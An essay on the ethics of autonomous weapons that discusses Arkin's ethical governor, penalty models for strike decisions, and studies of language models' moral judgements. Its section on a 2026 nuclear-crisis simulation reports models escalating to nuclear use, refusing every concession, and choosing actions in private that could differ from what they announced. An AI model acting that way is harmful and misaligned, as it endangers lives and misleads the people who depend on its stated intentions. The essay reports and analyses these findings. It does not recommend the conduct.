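Purves and his co-authors support the first premise with two imaginary soldiers. One is a racist who joins a just war because it lets him kill members of a group he hates, though he obeys every rule and shoots only enemy soldiers. The other is a sociopath who also obeys the rules and takes no pleasure in killing, but is indifferent to the harm he does. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to war.

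But that unease could have other sources. We would expect the racist, and probably the sociopath, to break the rules as soon as he thought he could get away with it. This is also why Bernard Williams wanted leaders who are reluctant to kill. A machine that reliably kept to the rules would not raise this worry. The racist also insults his victims by killing them out of hatred, which a machine does not feel. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) argues from this that a weapon that can't act for wrong reasons is morally preferable to ordinary troops, who may well do so. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also considers the argument unsound.

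If we stipulate that the rule-abiding sociopath will never misbehave, some people will still feel that his victims deserved to have their deaths matter to him. Others will no longer be troubled. The example gives us no way to decide between these reactions, so the first premise is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already accept it.

Purves and his co-authors also accept an odd implication of their argument, which is that their objection applies to a landmine that can tell a soldier from a child but not to an ordinary one. This is because only the improved mine would choose whom to kill, and it would do so without having the right reasons. They answer that sparing the child can outweigh the objection, and they generally allow the use of autonomous weapons that do significantly better than soldiers. That makes their position more reasonable, but it also means that the lack of right reasons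 can't support an absolute ban.

### Respect for the person killed

Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn do want a ban. In *The Morality of Autonomous Robots* (2013), they compare a lethal robot to a sophisticated mousetrap. It is acceptable to catch a mouse in a trap, they think, but a human being has a dignity that calls for something better. One can set out their main argument like this:

1. Whoever decides to kill a person must treat them as a person with dignity, and not as an object.
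2. Doing so requires some sense of how serious it is to kill a human being.
3. A robot has no such sense, so it treats everyone as an object.
4. So people must not leave the decision to kill to a robot.

The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* argues that moral agents owe one another respect in Immanuel Kant's sense, and that a death by robot can lack this respect without being any more horrible than a death caused by a soldier. The article therefore rejects as beside the point the familiar objection that soldiers have never treated their enemies with much dignity either. It quotes Paul Scharre, who says that no legal, ethical or historical tradition gives combatants a right to a dignified death.

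This reply makes the third step harder to defend. If only moral agents owe respect, a robot owes none and can't insult its victim any more than a falling rock can, but the commander who sent it does owe respect. The objection must then be that the commander shows disrespect by using such a weapon, which depends on what the commander knows and intends. It would be contemptuous to send a weapon to strike anything that moves in a village, but less clearly so to choose a machine because it is less likely than a tired soldier to kill the wrong person.

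The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2018) concludes that autonomous weapons can offend against human dignity in several ways, but that other weapons and technologies do too. She advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone, partly because the word has so many meanings. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, likewise note that critics have struggled to explain why it matters so much whether a soldier is killed by a machine or a person.

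### What the victim has at stake

Someone in the path of a strike might care very little whether the attacker is capable of moral judgement. In an example with invented figures from Philosophical Disquisitions, a soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, because he is slow and misses things, while a machine with no moral judgement does so 5 per cent of the time. In 1,000 attacks, the soldier would hit 200 wrong targets and the machine 50. Preferring the soldier means accepting 150 more attacks on wrong targets so that he can make the other 800 for good reasons.

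This is a strong objection to choosing the soldier at those error rates. The couple in the back room had far more to gain from a decider who found out who they were than from one who felt terrible afterwards. But the objection does not apply when both deciders are equally accurate, and in that case a victim might reasonably prefer that the decision be made by someone who minded.

It also overlooks people whom it is lawful to kill. A correct decision doesn't help them, but a reluctant decider might. George Orwell described how, in the Spanish Civil War, he had a clear view of an enemy soldier running half-dressed along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. He didn't shoot, because a man holding up his trousers was so obviously a fellow creature. The man had no right to be spared, and a machine that correctly identified him as a combatant would have fired. Such mercy may lead to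 other deaths if the man shoots somebody the next day. But it shows that victims don't always want accuracy from a decider.

### Answering to blame without pain

Zac Cogley argues that a machine could be morally responsible without suffering. A robot that works among people will make mistakes, so it has to learn from them, and people teach one another largely through criticism. A useful military robot would therefore need what he calls "machine guilt", which he thinks need not be painful. The robot would record that it had done something wrong and how serious the wrong was, then change how it rated its future options.

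For Cogley, what it takes to deserve blame depends on what blame is for. When we blame someone, we mark the act as wrong and ask the wrongdoer to admit that it was. A robot with machine guilt could do wrong, recognise its mistake when people criticised it, and tell them that it was changing. Cogley argues that it would therefore deserve blame within the area it had learned to work in.

Suppose such a robot bombs a column of soldiers waving white flags. The army could condemn the attack, then disable or destroy the robot. Cogley concedes that this wouldn't strictly be punishment, which has to harm someone, so he calls it "punishment*". He thinks people need the pain of guilt to learn from punishment, but that it would be better if a robot could learn the same lesson painlessly, and that anyone disappointed that it didn't suffer may only have wanted to hurt something.

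The account may include too much. An email filter also registers a mistake when a user corrects it, and changes how it sorts later messages. It could easily display a sentence acknowledging the error, but we don't think it deserves blame. Cogley would answer that the filter makes no moral distinctions, whereas the robot can tell combatants from noncombatants. But both would have learned their categories from examples that people had labelled, and it isn't obvious why a more serious subject should make correction count as blame.

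His robot's judgement would also be narrow. He compares the robot to AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any person but can't play chess. The robot might be excellent at recognising soldiers but have no concept of a lodger. An officer can wonder who the two adults in the house are because the officer knows about families, rent and spare rooms.

The relatives of the soldiers with the white flags might also expect more than Cogley offers. They would want to know that it won't happen again, and the robot's revised ratings would help with that. But people who blame someone often want that person to care about what they did. If that is part of what blame is for, a robot with machine guilt can't provide it, and the relatives would have to look to the people who sent the robot.

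### What onlookers trust and whom they blame

Whatever philosophers decide, most people may go on trusting those who seem troubled by such decisions. Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett tested this in nine experiments with more than 2,400 people, according to a summary published by the Oxford Martin School. They used dilemmas like the one about pushing a man off a footbridge. Participants trusted someone who refused to sacrifice one person for several more than someone who was willing to do it. In an economic game, they also handed over more money to the person who refused, and were more confident of getting it back. But people who approved of the sacrifice and said they had found the decision difficult were trusted just as much as those who refused.

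The summary suggests that inner conflict signals to onlookers that a person feels reluctant to break the rule against killing, and so probably won't sacrifice a friend whenever doing so would produce a better overall outcome. Machines calculate, and people can't attribute such feelings to them, which may be one reason we distrust machines with moral decisions.

However, being trusted is different from being trustworthy. In *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma are perceived to be more prosocial in economic games than they actually are*, Valerio Capraro and colleagues (2018) found that people who refused the sacrifice were less generous than others expected. If onlookers misread people in this way, they will probably misread machines too. An engineer could make a targeting system pause for ten seconds and display a message of regret before each strike without changing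 which targets it chooses.

People judge blame differently from trust. Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues gave participants a trolley problem in a coal mine, in which either a repairman or a repair robot can save four miners by an action that kills one. Participants rated how much blame the repairman or robot deserved, from 0 to 100, after learning what it had done. In the 2015 study, they only read about the robot. In the later experiments, which Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, report, the participants shown here saw a drawing of a mechanical-looking one:

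| Study | Man, sacrificed one | Man, did nothing | Robot, sacrificed one | Robot, did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 study | 60 | 12 | 40 | 29 |
| Later work, experiment 1 | 48 | 28 | 24 | 31 |
| Later work, experiment 3 | 50 | 32 | 34 | 39 |

In each of these studies, people blamed the man far more for killing one miner than for letting four die. The robot's choice affected their blame much less, and in the later work they blamed it slightly more for doing nothing. Malle and Scheutz suggest that participants found the sacrifice more acceptable from the machine because they pictured it as more rational and less subject to guilt. When the drawing showed a human-like robot, people judged it much as they judged the man.

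These results are fragile. An experiment with 941 people failed to reproduce the pattern, and in experiment 3 the difference between the man and the mechanical robot was not statistically significant. About a third of participants in the first two experiments also refused to blame a machine at all. The pattern disappeared in Scheutz and Malle's *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, where the story stressed that hitting the single miner would slow the train down. The 199 participants gave an average of 42 points of blame for the sacrifice and 22 for doing nothing, whichever agent made the choice. So people may tolerate a machine killing someone as a side effect of saving others, but not as the means of saving them.

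Participants in Malle and Scheutz's first experiment rated the human repairman as more trustworthy, reliable, intelligent and likeable than any of the machines, whatever he did. They also rated him more highly when he sacrificed the miner than when he stood by, even though they blamed him more. An army that wanted to escape criticism could therefore have a reason to use machines that people don't especially trust. These ratings don't measure how often a person or a machine would hit the wrong house.

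## What a machine without guilt could decide by

Ronald Arkin expects that machines will one day hit the wrong house less often than soldiers do, partly because they won't feel fear or anger. His ethical adaptor gave a simulated robot a number called guilt, but he never wanted to give it those other emotions. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he accepts that such machines would sometimes do wrong and argues that they only have to do better than people.

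Arkin gives six reasons why they might. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of a target, even if the delay gets it destroyed. It could carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that sees through walls. It could combine reports from many places faster than a person can. It could watch the soldiers beside it and report their crimes. It would have no fear or anger to cloud its judgement, and it need not share people's habit of interpreting new evidence to fit what they already expect. His example of that habit is from 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew believed it was a fighter diving towards them, although the ship's system showed it climbing.

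The point about self-protection is the most convincing, because it doesn't require the machine to be cleverer than a person. A soldier at a checkpoint may have two seconds to decide whether an approaching car contains a bomb, and may die if he waits. But the officer planning the strike on the rocket crew is in an operations room, not under fire, so being expendable would give a machine little advantage there.

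Arkin also borrows a list of motives for killing civilians from Hugo Slim's *Killing Civilians* (2008), and says that such thinking is alien to current work on artificial intelligence. That may be true of revenge, but the list also includes killing civilians to help win the war, or because they might become fighters later. A government can calmly decide to kill for those reasons and send a robot to do it.

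### The 2006 survey

Much of Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a survey that the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team (2006) carried out in Iraq. It covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. About 10 per cent said that they had hit or kicked a noncombatant, or damaged Iraqi property, when it wasn't necessary. Well over a third thought the military should allow torture, whether to save a comrade or to get important information about insurgents. Arkin also reports these answers:

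| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced an ethical situation and not known how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Very angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as troops with little anger. Troops who had lost a team member also reported more violations.

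The figures are less exact than they look. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) report in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* that, in the same survey, 13 per cent of soldiers had damaged property and 6 per cent had hit or kicked someone. They also report that 44 per cent of soldiers would turn in a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, whereas Arkin's figure implies 55 per cent. The troops were describing their own conduct, and some probably left out their worst acts. The most serious acts that Warner and colleagues list are hitting and kicking, so we learn little from the list about unlawful killing.

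The troops' attitudes are even weaker evidence. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* quotes an official who credited leadership and training with keeping troops from acting on their hostile thoughts. She went too far in saying that these troops had mistreated nobody, since about one in ten of those surveyed admitted to some mistreatment. But many more of them approved of torture than admitted to hitting anyone.

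A single survey also can't show that anger caused the misconduct, because soldiers who had seen the worst fighting may have been both angrier and more prone to misconduct. When Warner and colleagues later studied one brigade, the frequency and intensity of combat predicted misconduct best, and PTSD didn't significantly predict it after they accounted for combat. This hardly weakens Arkin's case, because weeks of fighting wouldn't make a robot more prone to misconduct either.

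A bigger problem for him is that people can improve. After the army's surveys, an American general in Iraq ordered ethics training for his whole division. Leaders showed small groups clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and discussed the clips with them for 60 to 90 minutes. Before the training, 13.6 per cent of the soldiers surveyed in the brigade reported needlessly damaging property. About three months afterwards, 5.0 per cent of a second sample did. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent.

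Warner and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison, and violence in Iraq fell between the two surveys, so soldiers may have had fewer occasions to misbehave. They may also have learned which answers their leaders wanted. But if even half of the improvement was real, a short discussion with their own sergeant prevented a good deal of misconduct, and a robot would have to do better than soldiers who had taken part in such a discussion.

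Arkin also repeats S.L.A. Marshall's discredited claim that few men fired at the enemy. The claim fits poorly with the survey, since it would mean that soldiers are too reluctant to use force. Neither source covers robots. Together they could show that soldiers behave badly, but we would still need to know how often a machine would attack the wrong person.

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin calls being human "the weakest point in the kill chain". But he supports a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons until they meet international standards, and he says a human must always bear responsibility for their use. So he isn't recommending that armies replace soldiers with the machines they have now.

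### Fixed rules

A machine with neither anger nor guilt needs something else to stop it from firing. Arkin's main answer is the ethical governor, a filter between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the robot's weapons. In the tests that Arkin and colleagues describe, that software tried to attack every enemy it identified, so all the restraint had to come from the governor.

The governor considers an attack only while three conditions hold. Someone has authorised the robot to kill, there is a military need, and a person has accepted responsibility. It then works through four steps:

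1. The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty. If it hasn't, it can't attack, but it can manoeuvre to get a better look.
2. The attack must not break any prohibition drawn from the laws of war or the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders about when to shoot. A single broken prohibition blocks the attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot tells friendly troops to take him prisoner.
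3. At least one rule of engagement must require the attack. Otherwise the robot holds its fire, even though nothing forbids it to shoot.
4. The governor searches through the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least damage to anything else. If no combination is proportionate to the target's importance, the robot doesn't fire.

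The third step is stricter than the law, which lets soldiers attack an enemy without obliging them to. This gives the robot some bias against killing. The strength of that bias depends on whoever writes the rules of engagement, since an order to attack every tank in the area would satisfy the third step for every tank.

In the published example, which Arkin and colleagues based loosely on a real event, an unmanned aircraft is hunting enemy troops inside a zone where it may attack them. It finds a group of fighters at a funeral in a cemetery and identifies them as the enemy, and its software orders an attack. The governor checks its prohibitions, one of which forbids attacks on targets close to a cultural landmark. The cemetery counts as a landmark, so the governor blocks the attack and reports the rule that applied to the human commander.

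Most people would approve of the result, and the commander gets a clear reason he can check. But the rule protects the cemetery, not the mourners. It wouldn't apply if the same fighters buried their friend in a field that wasn't mapped as a cemetery, or once they had walked far enough down the road. A soldier who held back because the men were burying a friend would have the same reason to hold back in the field.

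Everything after the first step also depends on the robot correctly identifying what it sees. If it mistakes farmers carrying tools for fighters carrying rifles, it will apply the rules correctly, but to the wrong facts. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that they assume accurate identification, which the technology of the time could not provide in most situations. They expected better sensors and faster computers to solve the problem eventually.

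The rules have to be complete as well. Suppose the aircraft finds a wedding where guests are firing rifles into the air. No landmark is nearby, and nobody thought to write a rule about weddings. The fourth step might save the guests if the aircraft counts them as civilians. If it counts them as fighters because they have rifles, and the rules of engagement require it to attack fighters, none of the four steps will stop it from attacking.

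In the case of the house with the rocket crew, the governor as published would check the crew carefully and the other occupants much less carefully. It looks for more evidence when the target is uncertain, and the crew has just been firing rockets. It would consider the two adults in the back room only at the fourth step, as expected casualties to weigh against the crew's importance. The officer asked for another drone pass because of those two adults, but nothing in the four steps would lead the robot to request one.

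### A price on killing

A designer could instead attach a large penalty to killing. The machine would estimate how good or bad each option is, subtract points from any option that kills someone, and choose the option with the highest score. This resembles the economists' model in which people weigh guilt against gains, except that the machine's penalty doesn't depend on what the victim expected.

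Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct strike is worth 10, a mistaken strike costs 60, and holding fire is worth nothing. If *p* is the probability that the target is the right one, then firing is worth:

10*p* − 60(1 − *p*)

This is above zero, and firing is worthwhile, when *p* is more than 60/70, or 85.7 per cent. A fixed penalty of 5 for any killing, correct or mistaken, lowers the value of firing by 5 and raises the threshold to 65/70, or 92.9 per cent. At 90 per cent certainty, firing is worth 3 without the penalty and −2 with it, so the penalty stops the machine from firing. With a penalty of 10, it would never fire.

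The designer could also get a threshold of 92.9 per cent by removing the penalty for killing and raising the penalty for a mistake from 60 to 130. But the two methods give different results for a target who matters little, such as a soldier whose killing is worth only 4. With a penalty of 5 for every killing, the machine never shoots him, because it would lose a point even if it were certain who he was. With only the higher penalty for mistakes, it shoots him once it is 97 per cent certain. So a penalty for killing can spare an enemy even when the machine is certain who he is, which a penalty for mistakes can't do. It might have spared the man George Orwell saw holding up his trousers, although only because killing him would have gained so little.

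The machine might also check its facts, as Charlie Kurth says anxious people do. Suppose another drone pass takes 1 point off the machine's score and would settle whether the target is the right one. At 90 per cent certainty, and with no penalty for killing itself, firing at once is worth 3 points. Waiting for the pass and firing only if the target is right is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, so the machine waits. If every killing carries a penalty of 5, firing at once is worth −2 and waiting is worth 3.5, so it still waits. The large loss from a mistake is enough to make the machine look again, and the penalty for killing matters mainly when it can't find out any more.

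The penalty may even work more reliably than guilt in one respect. Killing became easier for the men of Battalion 101 the more they did it, but the machine would deduct the same 5 points for the hundredth death as for the first.

This caution depends on accurate numbers. If the machine reports 95 per cent certainty but is right only 85 per cent of the time, it will fire on a calculated average gain of 1.5 points and actually lose an average of 5.5. A commander can also undo the caution by exaggerating the importance of a target. If he sets the value of a correct strike at 100, the machine will fire whenever its certainty is above 41 per cent, even with the price included.

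Guilt can also prompt people to make amends after a killing, which the points penalty would not make the machine do. After a mistaken strike, the machine would record a loss of 65 points and go on to the next target. Engineers could program it to notify an office that compensates families, but then officials would be the ones making amends, and they would need their own reason to do it well.

A justified killing would also leave no moral claim outstanding. Suppose the machine calculates that the couple will die and fires anyway, because stopping the rockets is worth more. The couple's deaths are then a harm cancelled by a larger benefit. Bernard Williams objected to treating outweighed obligations this way.

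The machine also couldn't detect that its numbers were wrong or that someone had defined a "correct strike" badly. If the definition covered every adult man in the district, the machine would calculate that a strike on any man it saw was almost certainly correct, and a penalty of 5 would protect none of them. Like the governor, it would have nothing comparable to Huck Finn's distress to counter a bad principle.

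### Trained judgement

A language model might do better, because it has learned from human writing that includes objections to bad rules. An army is more likely to use the model to give advice than to fire weapons, but officers could come to rely on that advice.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with people. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes two of the studies. One compared the models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set a person's own interest against the common good. When a better overall outcome required breaking a moral rule, the models usually recommended doing nothing, and they did so more strongly than people.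 This is the omission bias that people show about vaccines.

The other study, which had 490 participants, found the same bias. It also found that, unlike people, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" in moral dilemmas, so the wording of a question could change a model's advice. A model with this tendency might answer "no" when an officer asks "Should we bomb the house?" and "no" again to "Should we call off the bombing?" Maximilian Maier told PsyPost, in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, that nobody should rely uncritically on such advice.

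Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral choices. They concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models could not be upheld. An officer's reluctance may be misplaced, but it doesn't usually depend on how the options are labelled.

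A bias towards doing nothing would be safe in a weapon if doing nothing meant not firing. But if a model only supervises strikes that other software has already ordered, doing nothing lets them go ahead. The same bias that makes the model refuse to sacrifice one person for five could also make it leave a village undefended.

Engineers might then want to remove the bias. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that some biases serve people well, so deciding which ones a model should keep is an ethical choice. One suggestion it considers is to judge a bias by how well it works in practice. For a weapon, engineers would again have to decide how many lives to lose through hesitation in order to avoid a given number of wrongful killings.

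When *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) put ethical dilemmas to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet, a model occasionally declined to answer on the grounds that an AI has no personal feelings or moral preferences and can't make decisions. The researchers then sent a standard request to choose one of the options, and used the answers they got. Abstaining for lack of feelings is not much of a safeguard if the model answers when asked again.

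It is also hard to judge a model by its reasons. In *A moral Turing test*, also from 2026, participants often couldn't tell whether a person or a language model had written the justification for a moral choice. They agreed more with justifications they believed were human, regardless of who had written them. An officer reading a model's thoughtful case for a strike would therefore learn little about how carefully the model had chosen the target.

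### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Most dilemmas involve a single decision, whereas a crisis develops over many. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

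The table shows the percentage of games in which each model reached at least a given level. The percentages are out of 14 because each model played 12 games against the others and both sides of one game against itself.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear weapons used | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
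| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look more willing to start an all-out war than it was. It reached that level twice, both times because the simulation turned a lesser nuclear action into a full exchange. Only Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

But no model chose any of the eight options that were concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender, even when it was losing badly. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to yield, or that they may have treated every concession as ruinous to their reputation.

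GPT-5.2 faced a deadline in some of its games, as the officer did. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so time pressure may not fully explain the difference. Still, Payne warns that a model that looks restrained under one time frame can be dangerous under another.

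In some of these games, a model expressed doubt as an anxious person might, but carried on without stopping to find out more. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and, on the same turn, escalated to threatening a strategic nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 called a series of nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets".

Nobody could die in these games, and the models may have treated them as games. People in war games sometimes use nuclear weapons too, and Payne had no human players for comparison. But he cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne's results come from a few games per model, and developers have since replaced all three models.

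Cheung and colleagues found models that preferred to do nothing, while Payne found models that kept escalating. They tested different models on different tasks, so the results don't contradict each other. But they do show that an army couldn't assume a model that is cautious in written dilemmas would be cautious in a crisis. The governor's rules might be incomplete, but an inspector could at least read them and work out what they would forbid.

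### A person who decides and answers for it

Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, thinks that a person should make the decision to kill in close combat, and he supports this with a decision of his own that went wrong. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. His platoon had been fighting for 20 hours, and intercepted radio messages suggested that the enemy was tracking his men and closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly cost him his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

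Arkin could use this story just as easily. Ramos had elite troops, air support and decades of military doctrine behind him, but he still got it wrong, and taking responsibility didn't undo either man's injury. Ramos was under the kind of pressure Arkin thinks people can't handle well. A robot in the same position could have waited for better evidence, because it wouldn't have mattered much if the enemy had destroyed it.

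But it isn't clear that a machine would have held its fire. Ramos says all his information pointed the same way, and a machine with the same reports might have been just as confident. He thinks software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, and he would welcome it as an aid. He would also accept autonomous weapons in simpler surroundings, such as the open ocean or high altitude. But he objects to letting them choose targets in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that a machine can only compare such a scene with patterns it has learned, whereas a soldier can work out what the child is doing. His own mistake doesn't support that claim, since he and his men misread their own situation.

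The story is better evidence about what should happen after a mistake. Because Ramos spoke up at once, his commander knew what had gone wrong and who had decided it, and the wounded men had someone to hold to account. But we can't assume that most people would do the same. In the 2006 survey, fewer than half of the soldiers said they would report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant. The men Ramos's platoon wounded were also fellow Rangers, and people tend to feel more guilt about harming those close to them. A leader whose men had shot two unknown villagers might have been slower to report it.

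A machine's records could make it harder for people to stay silent about violations. Arkin suggests that robots could report violations by soldiers, which they could do without choosing targets. An army could also require a person and a machine to agree before anyone fires. Suppose, with invented figures, that each would wrongly approve 10 of every 100 mistaken targets. If their errors are unrelated, only 1 in 100 mistaken targets would get past both. If the same false radio message misleads both, as many as 10 still would. Requiring agreement would also block some correct strikes. If each rejects 10 of every 100 correct targets, and those errors are unrelated, together they would reject 19, and some of those strikes might have stopped an attack on somebody else.

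The person's approval means something only if they have the time to look, the information to understand what they see, and the authority to refuse. An analyst with 20 seconds for each name, as in the accounts of Lavender, can sign a form and take the blame while deciding very little. Ramos could truthfully say "it was my decision" because he had weighed the reports himself and could have told his men to wait.

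### The talks in Geneva

No treaty specifically requires a person to make the decision to kill. In October 2026, according to Anews, 163 states supported a resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. At the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva the following month, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting formal negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision.

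Under the two-year compromise that ended the conference, a group of government experts will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The Red Cross wants bans on weapons that target people and on weapons whose effects nobody can predict, and restrictions on the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would probably most affect those that rely on trained judgement, since a model's choice can depend on how someone words the question. It would affect a machine with fixed rules less, provided its designers could also predict what it would mistake for a target.
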